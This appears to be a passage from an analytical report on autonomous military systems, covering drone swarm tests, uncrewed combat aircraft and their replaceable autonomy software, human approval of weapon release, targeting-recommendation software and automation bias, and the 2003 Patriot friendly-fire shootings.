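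Observers also disagree about how common these attacks are. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls autonomous swarms "a battlefield staple" in Ukraine, while RUSI says that nobody there has used swarms on any meaningful scale. RUSI's judgement fits the numbers better. A hundred missions is routine use for one unit, but it is very few compared with the more than 7 million FPV drones Ukraine expected to build in 2026. In August 2026 Militarnyi still regarded combat deployments of swarms as tactical. It argues that neither side has combined coordination with large numbers of drones, because Russia has only the numbers and Ukraine only the coordination.

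### Tests away from the front

Armed forces and companies have also demonstrated swarms outside combat, and most accounts of the results come from them. In an early example, three US Navy jets released very small drones called Perdix over California, as the US Department of Defense reported in *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration*. The American software company Auterion described a live attack in a press release (Auterion, 2026). Rozouvan, in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, and Resilience Media reported on two earlier demonstrations of its software. The defence publication Janes attended the British test and described it in *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026).

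| Test | Drones flown | What they coordinated | Who chose the targets | Who made the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, October 2016 | 103 | Formation and group decisions | No attack described | US Department of Defense |
| Hawaii, November 2025 | At least 20 | Not disclosed | Operator marked vehicles | Auterion |
| Munich, December 2025 | 10 | Timing and division of targets | People | Auterion |
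| Florida, January 2026 | 3 | Formation and avoidance of conflicts | Operator | Auterion |
| Wales, April 2026 | 8 | Not disclosed | No live attack described; people would decide on lethal force | Applied Intuition UK, with reporters present |

The Perdix test remains impressive for its size. An official quoted in ExecutiveGov's *DoD's Strategic Capabilities Office Demos Perdix Micro-Drones* said that every drone communicated with every other, that the swarm had no leader, and that it could adapt when drones joined or left. A group of 103 drones has 5,253 possible pairs, so the drones may have relayed many messages rather than sending them directly. The official's claims were about flying as a group, not finding and attacking targets.

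In 2021 the US Air Force tested a more directly military form of coordination in its Golden Horde programme. Four guided bombs were dropped together and exchanged messages to determine which would hit which target, according to Scientific American. The Air Force rehearsed the tactics in a simulator that held a digital copy of each weapon. Dividing known targets among four bombs resembles the bidding problem and doesn't require a bomb to judge whether an object is a lawful target.

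In Auterion's Florida test on 13 January 2026, one operator directed three drones with armour-piercing warheads, which destroyed three separate targets at the same time. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the attacks, while the software handled navigation, formation and terminal guidance and prevented conflicts between the drones. The company claims this was a world first, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. Members of four US armed services watched the test, so the drones probably did hit their targets.

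The test is much weaker evidence of reliability. Three drones that each had only a 37 percent chance of hitting would still all hit about one time in twenty. The company called the setting contested and realistic but did not describe any jamming. It also didn't explain what information the drones exchanged. Three drones with separate routes and targets might need to exchange very little, so the test could have been closer to one operator steering a group than to a swarm.

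The Munich demonstration involved more coordination, according to Auterion. Eight short-range attack drones and two fixed-wing aircraft from three manufacturers flew together. People set the target, and the software handled the timing and divided targets among the drones. In Hawaii, the company's software ran on at least 20 small quadcopters. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said the design could support hundreds, but the company had not flown that many.

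In Wales, each of the eight quadcopters had its own human pilot standing by for safety. A manager at Applied Intuition UK, which led the work, said this would not happen in real operations and that there should be no limit to the number of drones in a swarm. Larger aircraft were meant to pass information to the quadcopters but did not fly that day, so the test demonstrated only the quadcopters' part of the idea.

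Two months later, Australian, British and American soldiers programmed groups of drones in an experiment on Salisbury Plain. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes the drones as "autonomously picking out targets among woodlands". The phrase could mean that the drones detected objects and showed them to a soldier, or that the drones chose which objects to attack.

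The US Army tried a larger group with live weapons at Grafenwöhr in Germany on 12 November 2026. An uncrewed ground vehicle launched 18 drones that formed a swarm and attacked one target, according to TV Azteca's *Drones kamikaze*. Another drone had dropped smoke on the target before the 18 took off. With a single known target, the software had to coordinate the approach but had little or no selection to do. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes the event as part of the Army's evaluation of options for future units. Soldiers also attacked with an ordinary piloted FPV drone in the same exercise.

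China's progress is harder to judge. RUSI points out that visions of Chinese drone clouds over Taiwan sometimes draw on light shows, in which every movement is programmed in advance. Scientific American reports that China is also developing the Jiutian, a ten-tonne aircraft meant to release 100 smaller drones at high altitude. The number of drones it carries does not show whether they would exchange information after release, as a swarm does, or simply be launched together as a salvo.

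### Does partial coordination already help?

Robert Tollast, who wrote RUSI's commentary on British plans, argues that armies should not wait for fully autonomous swarms, because focusing on them misses gains available now from software that lets one operator direct many drones. With a planning app, one person can direct tens of fixed-wing drones on long-range attacks and prepare a large salvo faster. He says there is evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, launched without such software, are less efficient than smaller ones, but gives no figures.

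Simple arithmetic supports part of his case. Suppose a defence has time to fire at ten drones and stops eight of them. If ten drones arrive, two get through. If 20 arrive together, 12 get through, because the defence has no time to fire at the second ten. If the 20 arrive in two groups of ten, far enough apart for the defenders to reload, only four get through. In this example, arriving together triples the number of drones that get through, and the attackers can achieve this with a synchronised plan and no communication between drones.

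A plan can also prevent duplicated work. Ten drones that each pick one of ten areas to search at random cover about 6.5 areas on average, but they cover all ten if a planner assigns one area to each. If three of the drones crash on the way, the planned group misses whichever three areas those drones were assigned. A swarm also covers only seven areas at first, but its members can redivide the work to search the most important ones first, then search the other three if they have enough battery. Adjusting in flight becomes more valuable as more drones fail or as targets move after launch.

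Tollast also suggests intermediate steps, such as drones that take a different route or return to their operator when they encounter electronic warfare. He describes this as technically undemanding, and the drones would not have to agree with each other, so it would avoid many of the failures caused by wrong or missing messages. Small drones launched from uncrewed boats have already destroyed expensive air defences in Ukraine, which shows that simple combinations of machines can be effective without a true swarm.

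The personnel savings are less certain. The British Army has only several hundred trained tactical drone operators, and Ukraine trained about 5,000 in 2025, so an army could benefit if each operator directed several drones. But Tollast himself notes that drivers, bomb assemblers and specialists in communications and electronic warfare support every operator. Even if one person directs ten drones in flight, other people still have to transport and arm them.

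Cherevko reports that swarm drones cost more than ordinary ones, which may limit large purchases. An army that loses most of its drones on their first flight has to compare the extra cost with the price of sending more ordinary drones. Tollast expects falling prices for processors and sensors to make swarm drones more affordable, and he openly argues that Britain should buy drones now and update their software later. His argument is convincing for planning, timing and spacing, where even limited software clearly helps. It is weaker for groups that divide and reassign targets in flight, because the combat evidence for those still comes mostly from three drones at a time.

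## Uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed ones

In human-machine teaming, people set goals and limits, and machines carry out parts of the mission. The US Air Force is applying it to air combat with collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. In 2026 two prototypes flew with software from three suppliers, and one of the prototypes also fired a missile and carried out a fighter pilot's orders. Software did much of the flying, but the Air Force says only a person may decide to release a weapon.

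The two aircraft are General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. Prototypes have a Y prefix, as in YFQ-44A. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026). Their expected missions include reconnaissance, strikes, electronic warfare and acting as decoys, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that most aircraft of this kind are intended to act as subordinate "wingmen" under a human's direction, not to go on missions alone.

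### One order, from pilot to aircraft and back

A fighter pilot can't steer a second jet by remote control while flying the first, so the pilot gives the uncrewed jet a task. For example, to have it patrol an area for an hour, the pilot marks the area on a tablet, sets an altitude range and picks what the jet should do if it detects something, such as report it and keep its distance. A data link carries the order to the uncrewed jet.

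On the uncrewed aircraft, mission autonomy software turns the task into actions. It first has to check whether the task is possible. If the jet has fuel for 100 minutes, needs 30 to fly home and must keep 15 in reserve, it can patrol for only 55 minutes. If the order is for a longer patrol, the software could reject it, shorten the patrol or ask the pilot, and its designers must decide in advance which it does.

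The software then plans the route. A patrolling jet usually flies an oval, and its speed limits how tightly it can turn:

turn radius = speed² / (g × tan(bank angle))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 800 km/h and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 5 kilometres. An oval with two straight legs of 40 kilometres is then about 112 kilometres long, and a lap takes a little over eight minutes. If a second jet flies the same oval half a lap behind, one jet points its sensors towards the expected threat while the other flies back, except during the turns. The pilot did not specify the turn radius, the size of the oval or the spacing between the jets.

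Separate flight control software turns each planned manoeuvre into movements of the control surfaces and changes in engine power. It also has to keep the jet from stalling or overstressing its wings, whatever commands the mission software sends.

The uncrewed jet uses the same link to confirm that it has accepted the task and to send its position and fuel level. If it detects another aircraft, it reports where that aircraft is, and the pilot decides whether to ignore it, have the jet follow it or prepare an attack. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and US Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* describes a test in which an uncrewed MQ-20 Avenger took orders from an F-35 and sent back the positions of aircraft that were broadcasting them, as most airliners do. The MQ-20 is an older jet that has stood in for CCAs for more than five years.

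An enemy aircraft normally broadcasts nothing, and using radar to find it would reveal the searcher. An infrared sensor detects its heat, but measures only its direction. The software can estimate the distance to a stationary object by flying sideways and measuring how much the direction changes:

distance ≈ distance flown sideways / change in direction (in radians)

If the jet flies 2 kilometres and the direction to an object changes by 4 degrees (0.07 radians), the object is about 29 kilometres away. A moving target makes this harder because its movement also changes the direction, so the software has to combine many measurements and may need to change the jet's course. An MQ-20 estimated distances from infrared measurements on 24 February 2026, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026). The company says the method lets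 its aircraft detect, classify and locate targets without radar emissions. It gave no error rates, and a distance estimate alone doesn't establish whose aircraft the target is.

The US Navy tested an order much like "patrol this area" in December 2025. A simulated F/A-18 fighter directed two real BQM-177A target drones to defend patrol locations off California (Southern Maryland News Net, *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*). When two simulated enemy aircraft approached, the drones responded according to their orders. The Navy did not disclose whether the response included a simulated attack, or who would have approved one. A Navy official quoted by NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, called the drones "fully autonomous". The Air Force calls its CCAs "semi-autonomous", although they also carry out a person's orders.

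### Software sold separately

Companies that build combat aircraft have traditionally also supplied the software, and a customer who wanted different software had to negotiate with the manufacturer. The U.S. Air Force instead buys mission autonomy software separately. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA, is a government-owned standard for connecting that software to the aircraft. According to Air Force slides, the aircraft's manufacturer provides the primary flight functions, and the software supplier provides the tactics and mission functions.

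A common standard reduces the number of connections that engineers have to build between programs and aircraft. Connecting six programs directly to two types of aircraft takes 12 connections. If each program and each aircraft type connects to a standard instead, it takes eight. The saving grows with the number of aircraft types. With five types, the standard reduces the number of connections from 30 to 11.

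The Air Force published A-GRA and a second standard in July 2026, and both separate mission software from safety-critical flight systems (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). This separation lets engineers change tactics without rewriting the software that keeps the aircraft in the air.

In test flights in February, General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, autonomy software from Collins Aerospace. On 12 February, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) said that the YFQ-44A had also started flight tests with Shield AI's software, Hivemind. That was premature, since Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* reported that the aircraft and Hivemind had not yet flown together.

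By 26 February, the YFQ-44A had flown with two autonomy programs in a single flight, according to Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026). The aircraft took off and flew to a set point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of test tasks. It then switched to Anduril's own program, Lattice, which completed the same tasks before landing. Switching programs in flight allows a fairer comparison than flying them on different aircraft on different days. But Anduril makes both the aircraft and Lattice, and it did not publish how either program performed beyond saying that Hivemind worked as expected.

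The flight also showed that the software is still harder to replace than an app. Engineers from the two companies had worked together for months and run many simulations, and Anduril called the integration "a significant technical endeavour". The standard probably saved them work, but they still had to test this program on this aircraft.

In June the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production and set up a competition for the software. Six suppliers joined the pool: Anduril, Collins Aerospace, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month contests, after which the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It can still buy licences from any of the six over six years, and will pay the full fee only if the software meets its users' needs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air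 Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Shephard's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* reported that Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said in late September that the choice was getting close.

Replaceable software could make development much faster. An air force may keep a jet for decades, but Shield AI expects that crews will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* lists updating an entire fleet at once as a benefit of the standard, but a faulty update would also reach the entire fleet at once.

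Faster updates also mean more versions to test. Three programs, each updated monthly and run on two aircraft, produce 72 combinations in a year. Helfrich argued in April, in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, that giving the military an "85% solution" today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. That standard is reasonable for a new patrol pattern but would be a poor one for software that distinguishes an enemy fighter from an airliner.

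### Who may release a weapon

On 10 July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Crews had first flown the aircraft with an inert missile attached to check its handling, then confirmed in simulation that it precisely carried out an operator's commands to the weapon.

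The test is evidence that the aircraft can release a missile safely and that the connection between operator, aircraft and weapon works. It had no real target to find, identify or hit.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. It also quotes General Dale White as saying that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

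These statements are consistent if the pilot approves an attack on a particular aircraft and the software does the rest, such as moving into range, passing the target's position to the missile and releasing it. The pilot would then be in the loop, and the CCA would be semi-autonomous under the American definition. But "parameters" could mean an area and a type of target. If the pilot set these in advance and the software then picked an aircraft and fired, the CCA would be an autonomous weapon system. The first interpretation fits the Air Force's rule better, but the Air Force has not published what the operator saw in July or exactly what the operator approved.

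The rule is a policy, and the Air Force could change it without changing the aircraft. Shield AI (2026) describes Hivemind as software that takes the role of a human pilot and can "reroute around or engage dynamic obstacles". Whether a CCA waits for approval depends on its software and settings, and the Air Force deliberately made the software easy to replace.

Approval also depends on a working data link. If an enemy jams it, a CCA that must wait for approval can keep patrolling or fly home, but cannot attack. This protects human control but gives the enemy a way to prevent attacks, so commanders who expected jamming would have a reason to approve attacks earlier and in broader terms. Human control is also limited after launch, because an AIM-120 uses its own radar in the last part of its flight and can finish the attack without help from the aircraft that fired it.

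### What "semi-autonomous" meant in each test

Manufacturers and the Air Force use "semi-autonomous" more loosely than the American weapons directive does. They also apply it to flights with no weapon or target, to mean that software flies the aircraft between a person's commands. Calling a flight "semi-autonomous" therefore doesn't indicate who would choose a target.

In the YFQ-42A's February flight, an operator at a ground console switched on the autonomy software and sent it commands for more than four hours, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* and The Aviationist. The software carried out each command, and the operator decided what came next.

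In another test that month, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 to manoeuvre, change its route, fly a combat air patrol and engage an airborne threat, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026). The company calls this a "live engagement", but The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes the threat engagement tasks as simulated. An F-22 had already controlled an MQ-20 in October 2025, in a flight that mainly tested radios and data links.

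In October 2026 an F-22 pilot commanded a CCA prototype, a YFQ-44A. The pilot gave broad orders, and the aircraft's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres, tasks or software. Shield AI later said that the software was Hivemind, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

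On 26 October, several collaborative combat aircraft flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*; UA.News). Shield AI, whose software the aircraft used, did not specify how many took part or which models. It is also unclear whether they coordinated as a swarm or each flew its own part of a fixed plan.

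| Test in 2026 | Who gave the orders | What the software did | Weapon and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFQ-42A, February | Operator on the ground | Carried out commands for over four hours | None reported |
| YFQ-44A, February | Not disclosed | Completed set tasks and handled changes in flight | None reported |
| MQ-20, February | F-22 pilot | Manoeuvred, patrolled and performed engagement tasks | Simulated |
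| YFQ-44A, July | Human operator, who decided on release | Ran the firing sequence within set limits | Inert missile, digital target |
| YFQ-44A, October | F-22 pilot | Turned broad orders into manoeuvres | Simulated |
| Several CCAs, October | Not disclosed | Flew in formation and practised joint tactics | None reported |

In these tests, people delegated much of the "navigate" function and parts of "engage" to software, and in the infrared test they also delegated part of "search". No published account describes a CCA selecting and attacking a real target by itself. The aircraft have mostly flown in small, planned tests. In September the Air Force was preparing to send them to Emerald Flag, their first large exercise, according to Trevithick (2026), *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*.

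A ground crew, rather than a fighter pilot, could command the uncrewed aircraft. In August five companies brought portable control stations to Ohio for trials, according to a U.S. Air Force list of announcements. A ground crew has more time for the aircraft than a pilot in a dogfight, but needs a longer radio link. Even if the software accepts one person's orders, how many aircraft that person can supervise properly is a separate problem.

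### Australia, China and Europe

An Australian test in December 2025 hit a real target, which the American test in July did not attempt. An MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia, destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile. According to Boeing, an F/A-18F fighter tracked the target and shared its data, the MQ-28 moved into position, and the crew of an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the attack. Because a crewed aircraft found and tracked the target, the test shows little about how well the MQ-28 could have done this with its own sensors. Having the E-7A's crew authorise the attack also spares the fighter pilot a task.

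There is much less public evidence about how China's uncrewed jets work with crewed ones than there is for Australia's programme, where the evidence includes who authorised an attack. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released footage of the GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed jet, in formation with a J-20 fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare aircraft. Chinese media have suggested that the second crew member of the two-seat J-20S could direct such aircraft. The footage shows that the three aircraft can fly close together, but it doesn't establish who was directing the GJ-11, which could have been flying a preset route or been controlled by an operator on the ground. China may well have tested more than it has shown.

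Some European developers put the software into existing fighters instead. According to *Stop Saying "AI"*, the German company Helsing flew its Centaur program in a Swedish Gripen in 2025 with a pilot aboard to supervise. The pilot makes testing safer, but the air force still risks a pilot and an expensive fighter on every flight. European companies are also starting to put autonomy software into uncrewed prototypes, according to Shephard's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts*.

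### Giving orders in ordinary language

In the F-22 and F-35 tests with the MQ-20, pilots sent orders through a tablet interface. They can only order the tasks its designers included, and they have to look down and tap the right options. Speaking would be quicker, and a language model could make it possible. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can also rewrite a sentence in another form.

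Speech recognition software would turn the pilot's words into text. The language model would then fill in a fixed form with fields such as task, area, duration and response to contact. An ordinary program would check the form, for example confirming that the area exists and lies outside any no-fly zone, and then pass it to the mission autonomy software. The language model would not fly the aircraft. Its slowness would matter less than in terminal guidance, because the pilot can usually wait a second or two for a patrol to begin.

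In 2023, Microsoft researchers tested whether users could control a real drone by typing requests in plain English. They gave ChatGPT a list of functions the drone could perform, and it generated code to carry out the requests and clarifying questions when a request was unclear. Current models are far more capable, but a civilian experiment with typed requests provides little evidence of how well a model would work with a pilot shouting over engine noise and a bad radio link.

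The main risk is that the model fills in a valid form that doesn't match what the pilot meant. If the pilot says, "Cover the northern ridge and don't let anything past," "cover" could mean watch or protect, and "don't let anything past" could mean warn the pilot of anything that approaches, block it or shoot it. A human wingman would draw on the briefing and shared training to interpret the order. A model may instead choose the most likely meaning without flagging the ambiguity. It may also fill an empty field with a plausible value, such as a height the pilot never mentioned.

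Even rare mistakes add up. If the model interprets 98 percent of orders correctly and a pilot gives 30 during a mission, the chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 percent

One safeguard is for the system to repeat the order and wait for the pilot to confirm it, as air traffic controllers and pilots do. If this catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance of at least one uncorrected mistake falls to about 6 percent. The safeguard works only if the system states what the aircraft will do. "Covering the northern ridge" repeats the ambiguity, while "Patrolling the northern ridge, reporting contacts, weapons off" gives the pilot something to correct. Busy pilots may also confirm out of habit.

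Designers can further reduce the harm from misheard commands by keeping weapons control out of the voice interface. A misheard patrol order wastes fuel, and the pilot can correct it a minute later. Approval to fire could require the pilot to confirm one displayed target with a separate switch, so that no spoken command could release a missile.

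## What a human supervisor can really control

A rule that a person must approve each attack prevents mistakes only if that person has enough time and information to refuse. A pilot who approves one missile shot by one uncrewed jet may have both, but an operator whose 30 drones all find targets within the same two minutes does not have both. Experiments and accidents also show that people sometimes accept a machine's wrong answer even when they could have checked it, although training and good design probably help.

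### How many machines one person can supervise

Engineers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a formula for "fan-out":

fan-out = (time each machine can be left alone / time each machine needs) + 1

Suppose a drone needs 10 seconds of an operator's attention, for example to check its route, and can then fly safely by itself for 60 seconds. In those 60 seconds the operator can give six other drones 10 seconds each, so one operator can handle seven drones, a fan-out of 60/10 + 1 = 7. With an eighth drone, each would fly by itself for 70 seconds, which is 10 seconds longer than is safe.

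In practice the number is usually lower, because the formula assumes the drones need help one after another and the operator switches between them instantly. If the operator takes 5 seconds to recall what each drone was doing, each drone needs 15 seconds of the operator's time and the fan-out falls to five. Jamming or bad weather can reduce it further by shortening the time a drone can safely be left alone.

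The formula also describes steady work, while attacks tend to come in bursts. Drones that can fly alone for five minutes have a fan-out of 300/10 + 1 = 31, so one operator could apparently manage 30 of them. But the drones may all reach the target area together. If they send 30 attack requests in two minutes, the operator has 120/30 = 4 seconds to look at each image, judge whether the object is a valid target, check for civilians nearby and respond.

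If 30 drones send attack requests within two minutes, an operator who insists on 10 seconds per request can review only 12. If the operator is in the loop, the other 18 drones hold their fire, and some will lose their targets or run low on battery. If the operator is on the loop, the other 18 attacks go ahead without human review.

ARI, an American policy group, argued in an April 2026 paper that on-the-loop supervision turns into rubber-stamping under such pressure. It wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. This rule would do little unless it also limited how many requests one person handles at a time. If 30 five-second countdowns run at once, every attack complies with the rule, but the operator has only five seconds to decide on all 30.

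### Software that recommends targets

The same problem arises far from the front when software searches intelligence and recommends targets to officers, because the software can produce recommendations faster than people can check them. Such software is not an autonomous weapon system, since people decide whether to attack and then send a separate weapon.

The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses machine vision to detect objects in drone footage and other images, and combines the results with other intelligence. According to Steckler, Maven sped up targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. He also cites an intelligence official who said that machine vision had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a language model made by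 Anthropic, had raised it to 5,000.

These numbers don't show how carefully people checked each target. Strikes averaged about 340 a day, far below 5,000, so officers may have set aside most of the targets they processed, or the system may rarely have run at full speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before the war, an American army corps using Maven with about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a team of 20 worked 12-hour days and processed 5,000 targets a day, each target would get less than three minutes of one person's time. The number of people who checked targets in the Iran war is not public.

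ARI says that the operations in Iran also produced documented targeting errors, and that it remains unclear whether analysts could properly assess the software's recommendations. In March 2026 a group of senators asked the defence secretary about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties. People also choose wrong targets because of outdated or mistaken intelligence, so a targeting error alone is not evidence that software recommended the target.

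Accounts of Israel's Lavender software conflict more sharply. The Israeli military has publicly described using another program, the Gospel, to produce targets faster, and has acknowledged a database that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence about members of armed groups. In April 2024 two news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published testimony about Lavender from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

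The military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described its software as a tool for analysts, who must check each target independently. The denial and the testimony may partly concern the same software, described differently, because a program that scores people for analysts to review could be called either a database tool or a system that identifies militants. But the two accounts contradict each other about how carefully analysts checked the targets.

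Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Review time and the accepted level of confidence could both have mattered. If the officers' figures were right, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people, and confirming that a target was a man would have caught few of those errors. But commanders who accept a 10 percent error rate also accept many wrong targets before any analyst reviews a name.

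### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The first error is easier to test, and Horowitz and Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

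People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. These percentages count every changed answer, including those where good advice corrected a mistake, so they measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it led them to a wrong answer.

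In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent.

Those percentages understate the problem, because they include many trials in which the advice was correct. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. If officers behaved like the cadets, they would approve about one in twelve wrong recommendations.

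The researchers suggest that military education explains the difference, but the study didn't test cadets before and after training. The cadets had also chosen a military career and volunteered for the survey, which they took three years after the civilians. Nobody in either group made a decision that could kill someone.

More reliable software may weaken human supervision. A 2016 review of earlier experiments, written by Lyell and Coiera and cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A person who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely. Neither aircraft study tested the second kind of error, failing to act when the system gives no warning. That error matters most for a person on the loop, who has to notice that something is wrong before stopping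 it.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American system that uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, but an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

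On 22 March a battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence. The jet's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. The UK Ministry of Defence inquiry also found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the known threat from Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

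No single failure explains the shooting, as the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament. US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The case is more worrying for anyone who relies on human approval because the crew did what the Army had taught them.

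Commanders then tried to get a second look before each shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot for decades, describes what happened. Units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that they could not fire. Later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or had forgotten, the order caused a launcher to fire. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor found a US Navy F-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it.

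An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the attack after the launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The officer had the authority to intervene but didn't understand what his order would do.

Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of these attempts successful and the ninth probably so. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same period, so the two wrongful engagements amounted to only one for every 20,500 missions. But they made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements. As in a drone's search for rare targets, a large share of attacks were wrong even though the error rate was very low.

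Putting a person in the loop does not necessarily solve this. In some of the friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He had warned of these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, based on existing research about people and automation.

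### What training and design can change

The Army has since taught Patriot crews to question the system's identifications, used situations like those of 2003 in training, and added more checks before a shot. Hawley considers these real improvements, but as of 2017 crews still had too little training and changed jobs before they became expert. They still made similar mistakes in tests when events didn't follow the script. An Army general described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic, and Hawley doubts that training can keep anyone alert at a screen for long.

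A weapon's design helps determine what a person can still influence. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode for being nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could adjust an attack. CSET compares it with Aegis, the US Navy's similar system for ships. An Aegis crew can separately automate identification, queries to an aircraft's friend-or-foe system and the removal of false tracks. This should let the crew keep the judgement it most needs to make and leave the rest to the system. The comparison doesn't show how much the design reduced errors, because the two services also train their crews differently and work in different conditions.

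In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the shooting and other accidents to how the military buys and develops software. People can distrust correct information as well as accept false information, so teaching crews only to be more sceptical could cause different accidents.

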